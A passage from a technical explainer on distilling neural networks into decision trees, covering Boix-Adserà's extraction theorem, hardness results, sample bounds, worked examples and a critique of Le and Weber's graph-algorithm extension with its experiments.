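Their algorithm relies on the influence of a variable, which is the probability that replacing the variable's value in a random input with a new random bit changes the output. Earlier methods put the most influential variable at the root and repeated this choice in each branch. For some functions, this produces a tree far larger than necessary, because a slightly less influential variable would have been a better root.

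Blanc and colleagues prove that a tree of size s can be pruned so that the variable tested at each node has influence at least τ there, while changing at most a fraction τ log s of the outputs. (Here τ is an influence threshold, not the norm bound in the τ-LRH.) The influences of all the variables in a tree of size s add up to at most log s, so at most (log s)/τ variables can reach the threshold. Setting τ = ε/log s keeps the pruning error to at most ε and leaves at most (log s)²/ε candidates for each node, all of which the algorithm tries.

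The algorithm can stop at a depth of about log(s/ε), because a random input rarely reaches any particular node below that depth. It therefore considers about (2(log s)²/ε)^log(s/ε) partial paths, which gives the exponent of log log s in the table when ε is constant. But the improvement is asymptotic. With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows nearly 1,000 candidates per node, which rules out almost nothing if there are only 1,000 variables.

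Before this algorithm, the fastest methods took d^Ω(log d) steps for trees of polynomial size, even when given a full description of the function. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still relies on the algorithm.

### Hardness with the source in full view

There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists for arbitrary distributions. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, show that finding a tree of size s is NP-hard even when the algorithm can make queries and the tree may be wrong on some small constant fraction of inputs. In 2024 Koch and colleagues extended this result to algorithms that may return a tree larger than necessary by any constant factor.

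The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge in a graph. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues define a function with one variable per vertex, which equals 1 exactly when the true variables are the two ends of an edge. When every variable is false, a decision tree for this function follows a path that outputs 0. If that path tests neither end of some edge, the tree also outputs 0 when only those two variables are true, but the function equals 1 there. The variables on the path must therefore form a vertex cover.

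A small tree thus requires a small vertex cover. Koch and colleagues modify the function so that a relative difference in cover size produces a relative difference in tree size, and they choose a distribution under which a smaller tree approximates the function poorly. Queries don't help, because anyone can compute the function from the list of edges without knowing the smallest cover. The problem remains NP-hard even if the algorithm receives the function as an unnecessarily large decision tree, together with a description of the distribution.

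This matters for distillation from networks because a short program can rewrite any decision tree as a neural network. If a polynomial-time algorithm could take any network that computes a small tree and return a small tree, then a randomized algorithm could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which almost no complexity theorist considers possible. Access to the weights is therefore not enough in the worst case, and a fast algorithm needs some further assumption about the network, such as the τ-LRH.

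Boix-Adserà's theorem on trees is consistent with this hardness result, because the running time it guarantees for arbitrary distributions grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. In Koch and colleagues' basic construction, r is at least the size of the smallest vertex cover, so 2^r can be exponential in the number of variables.

The hardness also comes from requiring the output to be a small tree. The polynomial-time query algorithms mentioned earlier avoid it by returning other kinds of hypothesis, such as the sign of a polynomial. That may be enough for a user who only wants predictions, but someone who wants to follow the computation step by step will usually prefer the tree.

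### Distilling in stages

If one algorithm distills F into G and another distills G into H, running them in sequence distills F into H. For example, the query algorithm turns a network into an explicit k-junta, and a simple program then turns the junta into a tree with 2^k leaves. Allowing each stage an error of ε/2 and a failure probability of δ/2 keeps the totals within ε and δ. If both algorithms run in polynomial time, so does the combination.

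Boix-Adserà proposes using this property to compare how interpretable classes of models are. If an algorithm can efficiently distill F into G, he considers the models in F at least as interpretable as those in G, since anyone can convert the former into the latter. By this standard, a network with a billion weights that computes a 3-junta is as interpretable as the junta's truth table. The standard measures how much computation it takes to obtain an explanation, so a network can meet it even if a person looking at the network would understand nothing.

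Agnostic distillation does not chain in this way. Suppose G contains only 1 − f, while H contains both f and 1 − f. The first stage must return 1 − f. The second stage then looks for the model in H closest to 1 − f rather than to f, so it returns 1 − f, which is wrong on every input even though H contains f. Chaining works if the first stage is ordinary distillation and only the second is agnostic, since the intermediate model is then close to f.

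### How many samples distillation needs

The number of random inputs, or samples, an algorithm needs is a separate question from its running time. Since f is known, the samples only provide information about which inputs are likely. Boix-Adserà studies the number of samples needed by ignoring running time and treating models purely as functions.

Perfect distillation means that for every positive ε and δ, some algorithm can distill F into the same class G. This is not always possible. For example, if there is only one input, a function f in F labels it 0, and the only function in G labels it 1, no amount of data helps.

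If perfect distillation is possible and the set of inputs is finite, the algorithm needs no samples. Let D be the uniform distribution over N inputs and let ε = 1/(2N). If g and f disagreed on a single input, that disagreement would have probability 1/N, which is more than ε, so g must agree with f everywhere. G therefore contains a model that computes the same function as f, and an algorithm with unlimited time can find it.

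If the set of inputs is countably infinite, such as the set of all finite texts, ln(1/δ)/ε samples, rounded up, are enough. Suppose the inputs are the positive integers, f is always 0, and G contains the functions gᵢ that equal 0 up to i and 1 beyond it. No gᵢ equals f, but each agrees with f on the first i integers. The algorithm draws n samples and returns gᵢ, where i is the largest sample. It fails only if the inputs beyond i have total probability above ε and none of them appeared in the sample, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. The general proof uses the same argument with a growing sequence of finite sets of inputs.

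For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 60 samples, compared with about 2,260 in the bound for learning a clause on 100 variables. Distillation needs fewer samples because the algorithm no longer has to work out which function produced the labels. Boix-Adserà suggests that a large company could train a model on a huge dataset and that others could then distill it with little data. But the theorem covers only a fixed class G, so it does not apply if smaller errors require larger trees or circuits.

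### Agnostic distillation can need far more

If no model in G matches f, the model with the lowest error depends on D. Boix-Adserà constructs an example with 2m inputs in m pairs. The source f is always 0, and each model in G outputs 1 on exactly one input from every pair. The best model outputs 1 on the less likely input of each pair. If the two probabilities are almost equal, the algorithm needs many samples from a pair to determine which is smaller, and it must do this for most pairs.

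He proves that at least m/(20,000ε²) samples are necessary for ε up to 0.01. With 100-bit inputs and ε = 0.01, this is about 3 × 10²⁹ samples. He states the result for δ up to 1/2, but his proof covers only δ below 1/70. With a single pair, tossing a coin achieves δ = 1/2 without any samples. For some infinite classes, Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David had shown in 2011 that no finite number of samples is enough.

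The number of samples needed for agnostic learning depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. A class with VC dimension v needs on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples. For distillation, Boix-Adserà first discards any model in G whose mistakes include all the mistakes of some other model in G, since the other model is never worse. The VC dimension of the remaining mistake patterns gives an upper bound on the number of samples. If F and G are equal, only f remains, and the dimension is 0.

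This quantity can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. Boix-Adserà constructs a class for which it is infinite, even though distillation requires no samples. For every positive integer j, the class contains a model that is wrong on only one input, and this input is different for each j. The algorithm picks j uniformly at random from the integers up to 1/(εδ) and outputs the corresponding model. For any distribution D, the expected error is at most εδ, so the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

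No quantity like the VC dimension can determine exactly when agnostic distillation is possible. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a problem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2017. Five inputs and 32 functions are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 5. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no property that can be checked in this way, on finitely many inputs and functions, determines whether their problem is learnable. In one case, the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether it is learnable.

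### Few samples, much computation

The sample theorems allow unlimited running time. If a network with 100 binary inputs computes a tree of size s, an algorithm could distill it perfectly without samples by comparing every such tree with the network on all 2^100 inputs. Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees does draw samples for arbitrary distributions, to estimate how often a candidate tree agrees with the network without checking every input.

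He lists as an open question whether there are natural cases where distillation is statistically possible but computationally hard. A 2023 theorem by Koch and colleagues seems to provide one. Converting a large decision tree into the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, even though it requires no samples because the set of inputs is finite.

Other theories of distillation concern how a teacher model's outputs affect the training of a student model. The student often learns from soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, attribute the benefit to faster optimisation rather than better generalisation. *Generalization Analysis of Linear Knowledge Distillation* finds a benefit for generalisation when the student is a linear model and the data come from two Gaussian clusters.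 Both papers take the student's training method as given, whereas PAC-distillation allows any algorithm that can convert the source model into one from the target class.

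## Extracting a decision tree from a network

Boix-Adserà proves (Theorem 3.6) that an algorithm can turn a network into a small decision tree in polynomial time when the network's activations linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. The theorem is restricted to such networks because the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary ones.

Suppose a network f computes a decision tree T with s nodes and depth r, so that f and T agree on every d-bit string. Suppose also that f satisfies the τ-LRH for the AND function of every path from T's root to any node. Then, for any distribution D, permitted error ε and failure probability δ, an algorithm can PAC-distill f into a tree with at most s nodes and depth at most r.

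If D is uniform, the running time is polynomial in d, s, τ, B, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), counting each run of the network as one step. For an arbitrary D, it is polynomial in these quantities and 2^r.

If the leaves' AND functions are linear in φ, the assumption about internal nodes adds only a limit on the norm. An input that reaches an internal node continues to exactly one of the node's two children, so the node's AND function is the sum of its children's. Every internal node's function is therefore linear in φ too. The limit on the norm has to be assumed separately because the sum of two vectors of length τ can have length 2τ.

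### Searching for readable clauses

The algorithm first lists clauses from which it might build the tree. It starts with the empty clause and works in rounds. In each round it probes every candidate on uniformly random inputs, then extends each one that passes by every literal whose variable the clause does not already contain. With 1,000 variables, the empty clause has 2,000 extensions and {¬x₁} has 1,998, one of which is {¬x₁, x₈₈₈}. Candidates that fail are not extended, but they stay on the list. The search stops when the clauses reach a chosen length R.

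We assume for now that R = r and that every probe is correct. Then the list contains the clause of every node in T. The root's clause is empty and starts on the list. If an internal node's clause is on the list, it passes its probe because, under the τ-LRH, a short coefficient vector recovers its AND function exactly. The algorithm then extends the clause by every possible literal, and two of these extensions are the clauses of the node's children.

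The leaves alone would not be enough, because the search can reach {¬x₁, x₈₈₈} only if {¬x₁} or {x₈₈₈} passes a probe first. Clauses of length R never need to pass a probe, because the search does not extend them.

A probe can also give a wrong answer because its random samples are unrepresentative. The algorithm divides a total failure probability of δ/2 equally among the R rounds, and then equally among the probes in each round. This requires few extra samples because the number a probe needs grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of its allowed failure probability. The probes in a round can share the same samples, since the probability that at least one probe fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, even when the failures are dependent.

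The counting bound keeps the list short. With the corrected tolerance, at most 2^(3k+2)τ²B² clauses with k literals can pass, and each has fewer than 2d extensions. For 1,000 variables and τB = 10, at most 204,800 clauses with three literals pass. Extending them gives at most 408 million clauses with four literals, out of 660 billion possible.

Some of the clauses that pass will be unrelated to T. For example, a neuron might copy an irrelevant variable, and the search would then extend that variable's literals too. These clauses make the search longer but do no other harm, because the next phase can ignore them.

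### Building the best tree

For each clause S on the list, the algorithm estimates

v_S = the average of AND_S(x)(2f(x) − 1) over inputs x from D.

The factor 2f(x) − 1 is +1 when the network outputs 1 and −1 when it outputs 0. So v_S is the probability that an input satisfies S and the network outputs 1, minus the probability that it satisfies S and the network outputs 0. If S becomes a leaf, the leaf should output 1 when v_S is positive and 0 when it is negative.

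These numbers are enough to calculate how often any tree built from the listed clauses agrees with the network. Let T′ be such a tree, and let T′(S) be its output at leaf S. Its value is

val(T′) = the sum of v_S(2T′(S) − 1) over all leaves S.

Substituting the definition of v_S turns this into the average, over x, of (2f(x) − 1) times the sum of AND_S(x)(2T′(S) − 1) over the leaves. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so only one term of that sum is non-zero, and it equals 2T′(x) − 1. Therefore

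val(T′) = the average of (2f(x) − 1)(2T′(x) − 1) = 2 Pr[T′(x) = f(x)] − 1.

The last step holds because the product is +1 when the tree and the network agree and −1 when they disagree. A tree that always agrees with the network has value 1, and one that agrees half the time has value 0. The tree with the highest value agrees with the network most often.

The algorithm estimates each v_S to within ε/s. A tree has fewer than s leaves, so its estimated value is within ε of its true value. The true tree T has value 1, so its estimated value is at least 1 − ε. The algorithm returns the tree with the highest estimated value, so that tree's estimated value is also at least 1 − ε and its true value is at least 1 − 2ε. The returned tree therefore agrees with the network on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

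By Hoeffding's inequality, (2s²/ε²) ln(4L/δ) samples from D are enough for a list of L clauses, and the same samples can be used for every clause. For a tree with seven nodes, a million clauses and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 713,000 samples. For uniform inputs, *Decision Tree Approximations of Boolean Functions*, by Mehta and Raghavan, gives a proof that counts possible trees instead of clauses. With 1,000 variables, this proof requires only about 200,000 samples, and the number grows in proportion to s instead of s².

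There are far too many trees to compare one by one, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems once and reuses the answers. Let best(S, t) be the highest value that a subtree with at most t nodes can contribute if it starts at the end of clause S. There are two cases:

- If the subtree is a single leaf, it contributes |v_S|.
- If it begins by testing a variable x_j, it contributes best(S ∪ {x_j}, a) + best(S ∪ {¬x_j}, b), where a + b = t − 1.

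The algorithm starts with the longest clauses. For each S and t, it tries every variable for which both longer clauses are on the list and every way to divide the nodes between the two branches, then stores the best option. The value of the best tree is best(∅, s). The algorithm takes at most about L·d·s² steps.

This method goes back to *Exact learning when irrelevant variables abound* (Guijarro, Lavin and Raghavan, 1999), which used it to find the smallest tree for a function given as a truth table. Mehta and Raghavan extended it to trees that only approximate the function. Their version considers every clause up to a certain length, so that length appears in the exponent of d in its running time. Boix-Adserà's search phase replaces the full set of clauses with a much smaller one, which accounts for his entire improvement in running time.

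### A small tree worked out by hand

One example is a tree on four variables that tests x₁ first. If x₁ is true, it tests x₂ and outputs the opposite of x₂. If x₁ is false, it tests x₃ and outputs x₃. The tree has seven nodes and never uses x₄.

A layer of four neurons can compute this tree. One neuron always outputs 1, and the others compute x₁, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and max(0, x₃ − x₁). On binary inputs, the last two are the AND of x₁ and x₂ and the AND of ¬x₁ and x₃. The network's output is the second activation minus the third plus the fourth. All seven AND functions of the tree are linear in φ. The AND of ¬x₁ and ¬x₃ has the longest coefficient vector, (1, −1, 0, −1), so τ = √3. The longest activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0), so B is also √3.

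The linear functions of φ are exactly those that are constant on each of the tree's four leaves. The best linear approximation to any other function therefore takes that function's average value on each leaf. For example, x₂ is constant on the two leaves where x₁ is true. On the other two leaves, x₂ is true half the time, so the best prediction is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. Half of all inputs reach those two leaves, so the average error is 1/8.

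| Clause | Smallest squared error | Probe | v_S for uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | passes | 0 |
| {x₁} | 0 | passes | 0 |
| {¬x₁} | 0 | passes | 0 |
| {x₂} | 1/8 | fails | −1/4 |
| {¬x₂} | 1/8 | fails | 1/4 |
| {x₃} | 1/8 | fails | 1/4 |
| {¬x₃} | 1/8 | fails | −1/4 |
| {x₄}, {¬x₄} | 1/4 | fails | 0 |
| {x₁, x₂} | – | none | −1/4 |
| {x₁, ¬x₂} | – | none | 1/4 |
| {¬x₁, x₃} | – | none | 1/4 |
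| {¬x₁, ¬x₃} | – | none | −1/4 |
| the 8 other extensions of {x₁} and {¬x₁} | – | none | 0 |

With the corrected tolerance, a one-literal clause fails with high probability if its error is at least 1/16. Only {x₁} and {¬x₁} pass. Each has six extensions, so the list contains 12 of the 24 possible two-literal clauses. The search takes nine probes.

In the second phase, the algorithm finds that {x₁} contributes 0 as a leaf. Testing x₂ there gives two leaves that contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 1/2, while testing x₃ or x₄ gives 0. Similarly, {¬x₁} contributes 1/2 if the tree tests x₃ there. A tree that tests x₁ at the root and then makes these two tests has value 1, so it agrees with the network on every input.

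The best three-node tree tests x₂ or x₃ alone, which gives a value of 1/2 and agreement with the network on 75% of inputs. Testing x₁ alone has value 0, because x₁ by itself does not help predict the output. A greedy method that always tests the single most predictive variable would therefore start with x₂ or x₃. It would need 11 nodes to match the network exactly, because each branch would have to test both remaining variables. Dynamic programming avoids this by evaluating x₁ together with the best tests that can follow it.

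The distribution D affects only the second phase. If x₁ is true on every input from D, then v_S becomes −1/2 for {x₂} and 1/2 for {¬x₂}. The tree that tests only x₂ then has value 1 and needs only three nodes. The algorithm can build this tree because both clauses are still on the list, even though they failed their probes.

### Why depth matters less for uniform inputs

The bound on the number of readable clauses grows as 8^k, where k is the number of literals, so the search is fast only if R is small. For uniform inputs, R need not exceed about log₂(s/ε), however deep the tree is.

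Mehta and Raghavan prove this by cutting the tree off at depth h. Each node at that depth receives 2^−h of the inputs. If we replace the node with a leaf that gives the more common output, the new leaf is wrong on at most half of those inputs, or 2^−(h+1) of all inputs. At most (s + 1)/2 nodes need replacing, so the total error is at most (s + 1)/(4 × 2^h). This is at most ε if h is at least log₂((s + 1)/(4ε)). The shorter tree uses only clauses from the original, so the τ-LRH still covers them. An algorithm can split its permitted error equally between the cut and the estimates.

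With R of this size, 8^R is proportional to (s/ε)³, which is polynomial. The number of candidates can still be too large to search. For s = 999 and ε = 0.05, the cut is at depth 13. With 1,000 variables and τB = 10, the bound allows 5.5 × 10¹⁶ candidates with 13 literals, out of 1.2 × 10³³ possible clauses of that length. The bound is a worst case, and a real search may keep far fewer clauses.

An arbitrary distribution can send most inputs down a long path. For example, a tree with only 101 nodes can test x₁, then x₂ if x₁ is true, and so on for 50 variables, stopping at the first false one. Under the uniform distribution, fewer than one input in 1,000 gets past the first ten tests. But if half the inputs from D have all 50 variables true, the tree may need its full depth. The AND of 50 literals is true on only one random string in about 10¹⁵, so a probe that uses uniform inputs would need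 at least that many samples to see one positive example. This is why the theorem's running time depends on 2^r. For a balanced tree, 2^r is about s, so the algorithm still takes polynomial time. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether an algorithm could be polynomial in r itself.

In *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc and colleagues asked for an algorithm that learns decision trees using only queries, in time polynomial in the number of variables, the size of the tree and 1/ε. Boix-Adserà's algorithm achieves this running time for uniform inputs, but it also reads the network's activations, so his theorem does not solve their problem.

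Vardi's hardness result for juntas also applies to trees with at most d leaves. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples in polynomial time under arbitrary distributions. The hard trees come from juntas on at most about log₂ d variables, so 2^r is at most about d. But if a network computes one of these trees and satisfies the τ-LRH with τ, B and m polynomial in d, Boix-Adserà's algorithm extracts the tree in polynomial time. Queries alone would also be enough for these trees, because they are juntas. The τ-LRH could matter more for trees of similar depth that test many different variables.

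### Trees extracted from trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees over 100 variables, five of each depth from 2 to 5. For each tree, he trained a 5-layer ResNet on random examples, using 100,000 for depths 2 to 4 and 1,000,000 for depth 5. He then ran the extraction on the trained network, keeping a fixed number of the best-fitting clauses at each length.

| Depth | Clauses kept | Accuracy of the five extracted trees | Average number of probes | Share of possible probes |
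|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 for all five | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 for four, 0.87 for one | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.94, 0.94, 0.87 | 28,035 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 for four, 0.94 for one | 52,943 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.94, 0.87 | 71,525 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 200 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.94, 1.00, 0.96 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
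| 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 for four, 0.97 for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Most of the imperfect scores are close to multiples of 1/2^r. At depth 4, for instance, 0.94 is about 15/16 and 0.87 is about 14/16. We would expect these scores if the search had discarded a true clause and the final tree had left out a test near the bottom. The one imperfect tree in the last row probably lacks a single test, since 31/32 is about 0.97.

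These results imply that training made the tree's own clauses much easier to read than most others. When the code keeps 200 clauses, it discards about 99% of the 19,800 clauses with two literals. A complete tree of depth 4 has four such clauses, and a random selection would almost never include all of them. An untrained network would do no better than a random selection, because its weights don't depend on the tree.

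But the true clauses did not always have the lowest errors. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 clauses of any one length, so keeping 50 would have been enough if they had. Only one of the five trees came out perfectly. Noise in the probes may be part of the reason, since each probe had 1,000 training examples and a clause with four literals is true on only about 62 of them.

The trees are also small enough to extract without looking at the activations. A tree of depth 5 tests at most 31 variables. Flipping a relevant variable changes the output on at least 1/16 of inputs, so a few hundred queries per variable would find all the relevant ones. Mehta and Raghavan's dynamic program could then consider every clause with up to five literals on 31 variables, since there are only about six million. The experiment therefore tests whether the clauses can be read from the activations, but does not show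 that reading them is necessary. Probing would have a clear advantage on deeper trees. A tree of depth 10 can test 1,023 variables, which allows more than 10²⁶ clauses with ten literals, but a search that kept 1,000 clauses at each length would need only about 20 million probes.

### What the method needs from a network

The theorem's running time depends on τ. Boix-Adserà's experiment doesn't measure τ because its code only ranks clauses against one another. A user who doesn't know τ can try 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, and check each extracted tree against the network on new inputs from D. A tree that passes this check is a good approximation even if the network doesn't satisfy the τ-LRH, because the formula that relates a tree's value to its agreement with the network doesn't require that assumption. If the assumption is false, the likely problem is that the search finds no good tree.

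The search phase is harder to justify when the data are not uniform. It probes on random bit strings, so the AND functions must be readable on inputs that the network may never have seen. Suppose a network learned from medical records with one bit for each diagnosis and each age group. A random string would put the patient in about half of the age groups at once. Training on real records need not make the network compute the right clauses on such strings, so a clause that is readable on real records could fail its probe. Probing on real records instead would remove the guarantee that few clauses pass, because that guarantee depends on uniform inputs. Boix-Adserà's experiments avoid the problem because they used random strings for both training and probing.

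Finally, the network has to compute a small tree. If it doesn't, the second phase still considers all trees of the permitted size built from the listed clauses and returns the one that agrees with the network most often, up to the estimation error. But the list may lack clauses that a better tree would need. Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees are almost certainly too limited for large language models, partly because those models memorise more information than a small tree can hold. He hopes the same two phases, finding readable features and then assembling a simpler model from them, will work for richer kinds of model.

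## Guarantees for graph algorithms and other tasks

Le and Weber apply Boix-Adserà's two phases to a richer kind of model, which repeatedly applies a small rule to every vertex of a graph. Some functions that would need an enormous decision tree can be written as a short rule of this kind.

### Repeating one small rule

A graph has n numbered vertices, and edges join some pairs of them. In a local-iteration algorithm, each vertex holds one bit and, in every round, computes a new one from its neighbours' current bits, the graph and its own number. After l rounds, the algorithm outputs the bit of vertex n.

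Le and Weber's example is two-step reachability: is there a path of at most two edges from vertex 1 to vertex n? Vertex 1 starts with bit 1 and all the others with 0. A vertex's new bit is 1 if its own bit or any neighbour's bit is 1. With four vertices and the edges 1–3 and 3–4, two rounds are enough to reach vertex 4:

| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
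| After round 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Graph neural networks have the same structure. Each layer updates a vector at every vertex using the vectors of its neighbours. In 2020 Keyulu Xu and colleagues argued that when a network's layers match an algorithm's loop, which is known as algorithmic alignment, training only has to find the rule inside the loop and so takes fewer examples. Le and Weber use this idea for distillation. They train a large network of any kind on the task, then convert it into a graph neural network whose update rule is a decision tree.

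### Why one tree is not enough

Le and Weber prove that a single decision tree that does the whole computation by testing edges must be exponentially large for two-step reachability.

They consider only graphs whose edges all touch vertex 1 or vertex n. Such a graph has no short path if the edge 1–n is missing and, for each of the other n − 2 vertices, at least one of its two possible edges is missing. For each of these vertices, three of the four combinations of its two edges satisfy this condition, so a fraction (1/2)(3/4)^(n−2) of these graphs have no short path.

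A leaf can output 0 only if the tests leading to it rule out every path. They must show that the edge 1–n is missing, along with at least one edge for each of the other n − 2 vertices. This fixes at least n − 1 edges, so the leaf covers at most a fraction 2^−(n−1) of the graphs. Dividing the fraction of graphs whose answer is 0 by this bound gives at least 1.5^(n−2) leaves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ for 100 vertices.

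The update rule, by contrast, can have a small tree if the algorithm gives the tree a list of the neighbours' bits, because the tree then only has to test them one by one until it finds a 1. But in the proof of their main theorem, Le and Weber use a different encoding, in which the tree must also look up the edges. One round at vertex n must then determine whether some vertex has both an edge to n and bit 1. This function has the same form as two-step reachability, and the same argument shows that its tree needs at least 1.5^(n−1) leaves. Reachability is therefore a good example of why loops help, but not of a rule with a small tree in the theorem's sense.

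### Running one path at a time

Le and Weber allow each vertex v to have its own tree T_v. For every path from a tree's root to one of its nodes, they replace the whole update rule with that path's AND function and run the algorithm for l rounds. This makes the output a function of the input. Their assumption, local-iteration alignment, is that each such function equals w·φ(x) for some w of length at most τ. When l = 1, this is the τ-LRH for the tree of vertex n.

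With more rounds, the assumption covers less than one might expect. In the four-vertex example, the path that detects the route through vertex 3 belongs to vertex 4 and tests whether the edge 3–4 exists and whether vertex 3 has bit 1. If this path is the entire rule, no other vertex has a rule, so all the other bits become 0 in the first round. Vertex 3 then has bit 0 in the second round, so the output is 0 for every graph.

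A path from the tree of vertex 3 also gives 0, because vertex 4 then has no rule. A linear readout with the zero vector computes these functions exactly on any network, trained or not, so the assumption does not require the network to encode anything for those steps of the computation.

### The theorem and its running time

Suppose a network satisfies local-iteration alignment and computes l rounds of a rule made of trees with size at most s and depth at most r. Le and Weber state that an algorithm can distill the network into a model of the same form in time polynomial in 2^(nrl), s^n, d, m, τ, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where d is the number of bits a tree can read.

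The first phase works as before, except that each probe tests the result of running a path's AND for l rounds. The second phase must build all n trees together, because one input follows a different path at each vertex. It therefore estimates a number for every combination of n listed clauses, one per vertex, so n appears in the exponents.

Le and Weber say that the algorithm is efficient only when the number of vertices n is fixed, the number of rounds l is constant and the trees are shallow. If the tree depth r is log₂ d, then 2^(nrl) equals d^(nl), which is d⁶ for three vertices and two rounds, and d³⁶ for six vertices and six rounds. Because a graph with a fixed number of vertices has a fixed number of possible edges, Le and Weber let the trees read additional input bits so that d can grow while n stays fixed.

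The theorem and the reachability result also apply to different cases. In the reachability result, a single tree becomes too large as n grows, but the theorem gives an efficient algorithm only when n does not grow.

Le and Weber compare their running time with that of flattening the computation into a single tree and applying Boix-Adserà's theorem. They estimate that the flattened tree could have depth r^l, which would make the running time exponential in r^l. But the depth is at most nrl if the tree computes the new bits of all n vertices in each round before starting the next. Each round then needs at most nr tests, because every path has already determined the bits from the previous round. With n = l = 6 and r = 5, this bound is 180 instead of 15,625. Boix-Adserà's algorithm takes time polynomial in 2 to the power of the depth, so flattening in this order also gives a running time polynomial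 in 2^(nrl).

The advantage of Le and Weber's approach is therefore that it returns n small trees, while the flattened tree could have up to 2^(nrl) leaves. The flattened version would also need a different assumption, that the τ-LRH holds for every path of the large tree.

### Gaps in the proof

The search is fast only if few clauses pass the probe. Le and Weber claim that at most 2^Θ(kl) τ² E‖φ‖² clauses with k literals can pass, where Θ(kl) means kl times an unspecified constant.

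The functions that are always 0 contradict this bound. Every clause in the tree of a vertex other than n gives such a function, and the zero vector reads it without error. All these clauses therefore pass even when τ is arbitrarily close to 0, although the bound then allows none. The proof wrongly assumes that each function contains a monomial with all k variables, but a function that is always 0 contains no monomials.

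As a result, the search removes no clauses for n − 1 of the n vertices. If each tree can read 1,000 bits, the search keeps all 1.3 billion three-literal clauses for each of these vertices. The list of remaining clauses is still polynomial in d for trees of constant depth, but then the algorithm could have listed every clause without probing. For trees of depth log d, the list grows faster than any polynomial in d.

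This phase would work if the network instead linearly encoded the AND function of each path, evaluated directly on the input without any rounds, because Boix-Adserà's counting argument would then apply to every vertex's tree.

Le and Weber restate Boix-Adserà's approximate lemma with the probe tolerance that makes it false, and their own proof covers only exact readouts. However, their algorithm uses a much smaller tolerance, 2^−((k+1)l+3) for a clause with k literals.

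With two or more rounds, the tolerance is small enough for any function that contains the monomial with all k variables. Such a function takes the values 0 and 1 and depends on k bits, so each of its Fourier coefficients is a multiple of 2^−k. The coefficient of that monomial is nonzero, so its absolute value is at least 2^−k, and a readout that lacks the monomial has a squared error of at least 4^−k, far above the tolerance. With one round, the tolerance is still too loose for clauses with four or more literals.

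Another problem with the second phase is that Le and Weber assume the leaves an input reaches in the first round determine the final output, but later rounds can test edges that the first round did not. For example, suppose vertex 1 flips its bit every round, and the tree of vertex n outputs whether edge a exists if that bit is 1 and whether edge b exists if it is 0. After two rounds, the output depends on the edge that the first round did not test.

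This invalidates the formula that relates a set of trees to its agreement with the network. It also undermines the dynamic programming, which optimises each subtree separately. In an ordinary decision tree, each input reaches one leaf, so the best choice for one branch doesn't depend on the others. But with several rounds, an input can pass through several leaves of the same tree. The theorem may still be true in some form, but this proof does not establish it.

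### What the experiments found

Le and Weber tested the method on graphs with six vertices, using six rounds. For each depth from 2 to 5, they generated a random tree for every vertex and trained a five-layer ResNet of width 1,000 on random graphs. They then fitted linear probes for the paths of the true trees, first with no limit on the length of the coefficient vector and then with a limit of 0.001.

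The table gives the average errors on new inputs. The "zero vector" column is an estimate of the error from always predicting 0. This estimate follows from the definition of the features. The features of five vertices are always 0, and for the sixth vertex, about one clause per level of its tree gives 1 on a typical input.

| Depth | Paths | Zero vector (estimate) | Probe, no limit | Probe, length at most 0.001 |
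|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 0.07 | 0.206 | 1.935 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.330 | 1.270 |
| 4 | 186 | 0.03 | 0.097 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 378 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.218 |

At every depth, the probes did worse than always predicting 0. At depth 3, even the unlimited probe did worse than always predicting 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25 for any function with values 0 and 1. The algorithm's tolerance is at most 2^−9, or about 0.002, so on average these probes were far from meeting it.

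The errors of 1.935 and 1.270 cannot be the smallest possible mean squared errors, because the zero vector satisfies any limit on length and its error is the share of inputs on which the feature is 1, which cannot exceed 1. Either the optimisation failed or the numbers are not mean squared errors. Le and Weber say they trained the probes on squared loss for 100 iterations, using projected gradient descent for those with a length limit. They do not give the step size or the number of training samples. Too large a step would explain the result, because the projection would leave the vector at the edge of the permitted ball even when the best vector is at the centre.

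A limit of 0.001 is also extremely strict. A vector of this length can read a feature value of 1 only if the activation vector has length at least 1,000. Le and Weber regard low error under the limit as evidence for their assumption, but the errors they report are not low. These errors do not show that the assumption is false either, since better optimisation might find much better probes.

Le and Weber also tested a simplified version of the whole method. At each length, they kept the k clauses with the lowest probe error, as Boix-Adserà had done. Even for six vertices, there were too many combinations of clauses to compute a number for each, so they used the measured agreement between candidate models and the network instead.

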